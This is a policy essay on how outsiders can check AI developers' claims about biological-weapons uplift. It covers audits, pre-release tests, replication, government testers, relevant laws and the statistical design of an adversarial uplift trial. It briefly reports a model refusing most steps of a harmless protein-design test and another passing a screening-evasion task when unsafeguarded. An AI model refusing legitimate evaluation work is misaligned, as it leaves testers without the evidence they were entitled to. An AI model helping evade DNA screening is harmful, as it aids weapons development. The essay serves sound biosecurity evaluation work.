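Companies can reasonably object that a reviewer might reveal trade secrets. One solution is to let the reviewer see the secrets and tell the public whether they matter. METR did this in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, the redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions. Readers then have to trust METR instead of the four companies.

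OpenAI involved outsiders earlier when it was preparing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties saw drafts of the company's risk assessments, including work on training the model to be more dangerous, and suggested changes while the company could still decide not to release the model.

The verdict on Mythos 5.1's biological risk seems to have had less outside scrutiny than other parts of the assessment. The reviewers who questioned the token budget also complained that Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but had reported no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. They wanted at least the kind of review SecureBio had described in a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. In such a review, an assessor sees all the unpublished data behind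 the verdict, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic may have had its verdict checked without reporting it, but that wouldn't reassure the public.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its public mission. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested a review of the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractors' filters.

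### Testing the model

A reviewer who only reads the company's data can't learn what the company never measured. Testing the product adds new evidence, mostly about what customers can get from it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes sending OpenAI's model a mix of harmless and dangerous biology requests after its limited release in June. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. If each refusal were independent, someone making three high-risk requests would have a 71% chance of getting at least one answer, compared with 27% at a refusal rate of 90%.

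Before the release, SecureBio had also tested an unsafeguarded version. One task required the model to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA suppliers' screening software. The safeguarded version refused outright, while the unsafeguarded version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, usually by finding a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. An outsider with only the safeguarded version could have truthfully reported that the model gave no help with the task.

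In April, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 during about a week of access. OpenAI's outer filters were turned off, but the model was still trained to refuse. It refused so many of the steps in a protein design test that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. Some responses began with a refusal and then did part of the work anyway, so even counting refusals was difficult.

Testers depend on companies for this access, and a company can stop inviting a tester that embarrasses it. SecureBio has published rules meant to protect its independence. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, although it sometimes charges companies for its costs. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings. It also keeps some test questions private so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the others.

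These rules can't make a company provide access. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* complains that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what outsiders may test, and that nothing obliges companies to act on the findings. METR's May review shows that a reviewer can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public, but nobody can tell how often reviewers have softened their criticism to keep their access.

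### Repeating the study

If somebody else repeats a study and gets the same result, that result is less likely to be due to one company's choice of questions, participants or graders. A repeat can also expose a weakness in the original test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of VCT with one correct choice per question, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder multiple-response version, and Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show the improvement.

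An uplift trial is harder to repeat than a benchmark, which takes only a computer and access to the model. The trial also needs new participants, expert graders and often a version of the model without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough to repeat a study, because the original may have used private questions, private software or a version of the model that the company never released. Access isn't a problem with open-weight models. Anyone who doubts Reflection AI's results for Beam can download the model, though they would still need to recruit another twenty people.

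The law can also make checking harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish their results, could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often test similar but harmless procedures, which others can repeat more easily.

Outsiders have run large studies, but Active Site's trial in Cambridge used a mix of models from three companies, so it didn't test any one company's claim. Companies now also replace their models faster than anyone can organise a second trial of that size.

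### Government testers

Governments can get access that most researchers can't, and they already have staff cleared to see secret information about weapons. The UK's AISI tests whether models can help with biology, chemistry and hacking, among other things, and tries to get past their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, concentrates on risks to national security, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate entries for biological evaluations by CAISI and SecureBio.

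Both institutes test unreleased models under agreements with the companies and have to protect the companies' confidential information when they publish. AISI has been fairly open about hacking. For example, Digital Today reports that the institute published GPT-5.5's average success rate of 71.4% on its hardest set of hacking tasks. Its trends report was less specific about biology, comparing the best models of different years with human experts. Findings about nuclear weapons, like those from the US government's tests of Anthropic's models, may never become public.

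Governments have interests of their own too. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, and sceptics can check many of them because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The Department of Commerce, which tests American models through CAISI, also issued the June export order against Anthropic, so it can restrict the models it tests. The British government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to promote the use of AI in public services. These interests are a reason to want tests from more than one government, though they don't show that either institute has changed a result.

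### What the law requires

The Belfer Center at Harvard points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or requiring outside audits. Developers do have some legal duties to test their models, disclose the results and tell the truth about them.

| Law | Tests | Disclosure | Truthful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk by methods they choose, and follow their own published framework | The framework, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new frontier model | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
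| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, with serious incidents reported to the state within 72 hours | Penalties for false statements |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Required for the most capable models; the code adds independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Fines for giving the regulator incorrect or misleading information |
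| US securities law | None | Facts that investors need so that other statements don't mislead them | No false or misleading statements about matters important to investors |

SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside testers were involved, but doesn't require it to use any. The law's ban on false statements applies to exaggeration as well as denial, so a company that invented a danger to attract customers could be breaking the law. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They have to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

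The EU code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes furthest on outside testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the code requires independent assessors under specified conditions, but that experts disagree about how the assessments should work and what assessors should publish. A company doesn't need outside assessors if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The AI Office can also check a claim without the developer's invitation, by evaluating the model itself or appointing experts to do so.

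Securities law concerns investors rather than public safety, but it applies to companies that overstate a model's abilities and to companies that hide its dangers. When a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A verdict such as "we judge that the model does not meet the threshold" is an opinion, which is harder to prove false. In the *Omnicare* case in 2015, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can still be unlawful if the company doesn't hold it, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading. A company that gave investors a reassuring verdict but left out a test of the model that contradicted it could therefore be liable.

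Proving any of this would usually require the company's unpublished records. Courts can order a company to hand them over, and employees may already have seen them. SB 53 protects some employees who report that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Those employees may be the only people outside management who know, for example, that a company ran twenty tests and published the results of ten.

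Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of a more regular arrangement, in which independent organisations would check AI systems against safety standards and give a seal of approval to those that pass. Developers would take part voluntarily. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys, and to offer some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. SecureBio would probably get more work under such a system. The protection would need careful limits, since a company could otherwise pass an easy test and use the result as a defence when somebody got hurt.

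## What study would settle a dispute about weapons uplift?

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, X, helps people make biological weapons, and a critic replies that this is hype. Outside testers could spend a year and several million dollars on the question without settling it, because both could be right. The developer may mean that X helps a trained biologist more than a search engine does, while the critic may mean that X helps a beginner no more than a model anyone can download for free.

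### From a quarrel to a claim

A trial can only test a claim that might turn out to be false. To get one, the two sides have to agree on six details:

| Detail | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Adults who have taken a college biology course but have no biology degree | One side talks about beginners and the other about experts |
| Task | Three harmless laboratory tasks that resemble making a virus, within eight weeks | A good written plan passes for a laboratory result |
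| Baseline | The internet with AI tools blocked and, separately, the best open-weight model | The same result looks large or small depending on the comparison |
| Version | The copy of X that the developer saved on 4 January 2027, without refusals or filters | The developer updates the model halfway through |
| Size of effect | X at least doubles the success rate | Any help at all could count as a win |
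| Date | Results by the end of 2027, for people as they use AI that year | Either side can wait for a better model or more skilled users |

The critic needs a claim as definite as the developer's, such as that X makes no difference, because calling the developer's claim "hype" is compatible with almost any result. The true effect may fall between the two claims, in which case both are wrong.

Researchers have suggested very different minimum effect sizes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* sets the minimum at a rise of 10% of a score's scale, or 10 percentage points for a success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in Active Site's Cambridge trial, a 10-point rise takes the rate to 16.6%, and a fivefold increase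 takes it to 33%.

The outcome of the dispute can depend on how large an increase in success is chosen as the threshold. For example, the Cambridge results were strong evidence against a fivefold increase in novices' success with the models of mid-2025, but left open whether those models doubled it.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of one on AI risk in March 2024, and it later collected the predictions for the Cambridge trial. In a trial of X, the developer and the critic would both approve the tasks, then each write down the success rate they expect in each group.

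Written predictions stop people from saying afterwards that they knew the result all along. The Cambridge forecasters had expected models to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%, so nobody could call the lack of a clear effect obvious. Luca Righetti, who helped lead the trial, recommends such predictions in a February 2026 post for METR about the trial's lessons.

The testers would also register their plan by depositing a dated copy that they can't quietly change. Hong and colleagues registered the Cambridge trial before it began, and a fuller analysis plan before they learned which group was which. They still lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original target, and switched statistical tests because so few people had succeeded. Since they didn't yet know who had used the models, they couldn't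 have picked these changes to favour one side.

A detailed plan for a weapons study may be too sensitive to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent reviewers check the methods before the study starts. When choosing methods, the two sides could start with the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which adapt the practices of fields such as medicine and economics.

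### Who gets which model

The main trial would randomly assign novices to use the internet alone, the internet and the best open-weight model, or the internet and X, which the developer would have to supply without safeguards. X would also do the desk work by itself, such as choosing materials and writing out a procedure. If X chose correctly on its own but people using it chose wrongly, their mistakes would come from how they used it.

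Two smaller groups of trained biologists, one with X and one without, would attempt a harder but equally harmless project outside their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that even people with basic university training may gain more than novices. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new, but wants researchers to start piloting them now.

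Researchers often have to compromise on recruitment. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One had wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time costs too much. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

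The version of X must stay the same throughout the study. One interviewee, who was planning a hacking study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. In the Cambridge study, participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Adding models was reasonable in a study of the best models available, but it would ruin a test of one model.

Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. The testers can hide which model it is, as Reflection AI did by giving Beam and Kimi K3 aliases. This would avoid most of the problem when comparing X with the open-weight model. The people judging the results also shouldn't know who had which model. In Cambridge, two couriers collected samples that carried only a code, and the staff mixed the groups' samples before measuring them.

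Some people in the internet-only group may secretly use AI. In a drug trial the comparison group usually can't get the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI tools on its laptops and network, and 4 of the 76 people in its internet-only group still admitted to using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest letting participants confess without penalty after the trial. Undetected cheating makes a model look less useful than it is. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used a model as good as X, the measured gain would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need over 50% more people to detect it.

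### How many people it takes

The size of the trial depends on how rare success is and how small a difference the trial must be able to detect. If *p*₁ is the success rate without X and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm: if X makes no difference, the trial will wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives

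> *n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

Each group therefore needs about 320 people, more than four times as many as in Cambridge. Hong and colleagues had calculated that about 75 per group would be enough, even with 90% power, because their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm. That replaces the 0.84 with 1.64 and makes the trial about two thirds larger:

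| Success without X | Success with X | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | 320 | 530 |
| 6.6% | 16.6% (10 points more) | 160 | 260 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points more) | 80 | 130 |
| 6.6% | 33% (five times) | 30 | 50 |
| 30% | 60% (double, on an easier task) | 40 | 65 |

A trial of an easier task needs many fewer participants, because doubling a 30% success rate changes the result for far more people than doubling a 6.6% rate. Active Site likewise found it easier to detect differences on single tasks and steps, where more people succeeded. But success at an easier task is weaker evidence that someone could make a weapon.

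Testers can also reduce the number of participants they need by recording intermediate steps. If X doubles the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, detecting the effect from the number who finish takes about 400 people per group. If the testers instead divide the work into five stages and record how far each person gets, about 100 per group is enough, assuming that people are spread evenly among the stages and that X doubles the odds of reaching every stage. Fewer people are needed because this method also uses the progress of the roughly 90% who don't finish.

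Progress on individual steps doesn't always lead to completion, though. In Cambridge, people with models were ahead on nearly every step, but slightly fewer of them completed all the core tasks. The two sides should therefore agree in advance to treat completion as the main result and progress on the steps as supporting evidence.

Having a single main result also avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons. The threshold-exceedance trial compared many scores, so it used a Bonferroni correction, which reduces chance findings by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, this nearly doubles the number of people needed. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and would report the results both with and without them.

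The comparison with the open-weight model needs the most participants. If 10% of people succeed with the free model and 13.2% with X, detecting the difference takes about 1,570 people per group, or about 500 if the analysis uses the five stages. Critics often say that a new model adds little to what is already free, and a trial of ordinary size is least able to settle that part of the dispute.

A trial with three groups of 320 would need 960 people. Active Site's laboratory took 153 at a time for eight weeks, so it would need seven rounds, or more than a year. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate the new trial would cost about $12 million, though probably less, because Righetti says most of the expense is fixed. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can run such an operation, a bigger obstacle than money. A team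 of four spent more than a year on the Cambridge trial.

### Which results would change whose mind

The two sides could fix the following rule before the trial. The critic is wrong if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain is above zero. The developer is wrong if the whole interval is below 6.6 percentage points, the gain that would double the Cambridge success rate. Suppose 21 of the 320 people with the internet alone succeed:

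| Successes among 320 people with X | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7.5 | 2.8 to 12.2 | The critic was wrong |
| 23 | 0.6 | −3.3 to 4.5 | The developer was wrong |
| 33 | 3.8 | −0.5 to 8.0 | Undecided |

With 45 successes, the critic would have to accept that X helps novices, although the trial wouldn't prove that it doubles their success. With 23, the developer would have to withdraw the claim about novices. Vaccaro and colleagues insist that testers who reach a reassuring conclusion show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, not just that they found no significant difference. If X really made no difference, a trial of this size would rule out a 6.6-point gain about 92% of the time.

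If a study required the observed success rate to at least double, and X exactly doubled people's chances, luck would put the result below that threshold about half the time, however many people took part. The threshold-exceedance framework has the same weakness, because it requires the observed rise to reach 10% of the scale.

Results from the other groups could also change minds. If people did as well with the open-weight model as with X, the critic could fairly say that withholding X would protect hardly anyone, even if people did better with X than with the internet. If only the trained biologists gained from X, the critic would be right about beginners, but the developer would still have a reason to worry about skilled teams.

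An uplift result should change estimates of real harm less than it seems to, because an attack depends on much more than a model's help. When Parry and colleagues asked the Cambridge forecasters what a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would mean, the forecasters associated it with twice the chance of a major human-caused outbreak.

### If X is out of date by then

Four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, so Righetti doesn't expect a trial for every release and instead proposes running one about every six months, on several models at once, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. If continuous evidence were needed, testers could keep recruiting new participants as new models appeared.

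Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running a new trial only when the estimate crosses a set limit. The idea is sensible, but there are too few comparable trials to fit such a formula. Their own list of public studies has nine entries, four of which give no sample size.

Even a late result is useful, especially if it shows uplift. If X doubled novices' success rate, a more capable successor probably would too. A finding that X made no difference is much weaker evidence about the successor, so it goes out of date sooner.

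Righetti thinks companies can wait for a trial only if they can still tighten a model's safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore need the result before release. Safeguards can take months to develop, and Righetti wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are necessary.

### If the test misses the hard part

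If the hardest part of making a weapon is producing enough of it, a trial that doesn't test production could mislead. X might double people's success at every task in the trial and still leave attackers unable to produce enough. Or it might not help with those tasks but be excellent at solving production problems. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

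The best protection is to ask both sides and independent biosecurity experts which steps they think stop most attackers, then include a harmless substitute for each in the trial. A critic who says beforehand that growing cells is the real obstacle can't dismiss the cell-growing result afterwards.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the substitutes as well. They would rate tasks on features such as the expertise, time and materials required, then test whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. In the body of their paper, they suggest that a substitute should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. In the appendix, they would accept a correlation of 0.25 between the uplift on two tasks, which explains about 6% of the variation. That seems far too low for a decision about weapons. Nobody can run the check on a real weapon, so the inference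 from substitutes to weapons will always require judgement.

A complete test would be dangerous because successful participants would have made a weapon. The Cambridge tasks avoided this danger by using unrelated, low-risk materials, but as a result nobody had to carry out a complete project. A harmless project that ran from start to finish would test more of what an attacker has to do. For example, participants could be asked to make yeast produce a harmless protein, which would require them to order everything they need, set up the equipment themselves and get the whole process working.

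Even the marking scheme can be dangerous, so Reflection AI's consultants deliberately left several key items out of the one for the Beam trial to stop it from serving as a guide. This was responsible, but it means a plan could get full marks and still be missing something essential. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, which would catch some of these omissions because a plan missing something essential would fail in the lab.

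### If the real attackers never enrol

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to study students and professionals, whose motives and constraints, Paskov and colleagues note, differ from an attacker's. A student paid by the hour may give up on a failing culture that a fanatic would work on for another year. A large bonus for success would make participants more persistent but also give the internet-only group a stronger reason to cheat.

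Testers can only partly solve this problem, by checking whether persistent or skilled people gain more than others and by reporting the best participants' results as well as the average. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in cell growing, the only main task with enough successes. They found no clear sign that reasoning ability, experience in biology or experience with AI changed how much the models helped. If X helped all kinds of people about equally, it would be more reasonable to expect it to help attackers too. A trial of novices would still provide little evidence about scientists in a state weapons programme. The only evidence about them may come from intelligence and AI companies' own records.

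### What no trial can decide

Suppose the trial goes perfectly and everyone agrees that X raises novices' success at the harmless tasks from 6.6% to 13.2%. The developer may still want to restrict X, and the critic may still want it released, because they weigh its risks and benefits differently or disagree about whether a private company should decide for everyone.

The two sides have to make some of these value judgements before the trial. A 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real doubling make sense if a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss. People who think a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm should want 95% power, meaning a 5% risk of a miss, which takes about 210 more people per group. At the Cambridge trial's cost per participant, that would add about $2.6 million per group, and the two sides have to decide whether it is worth paying.
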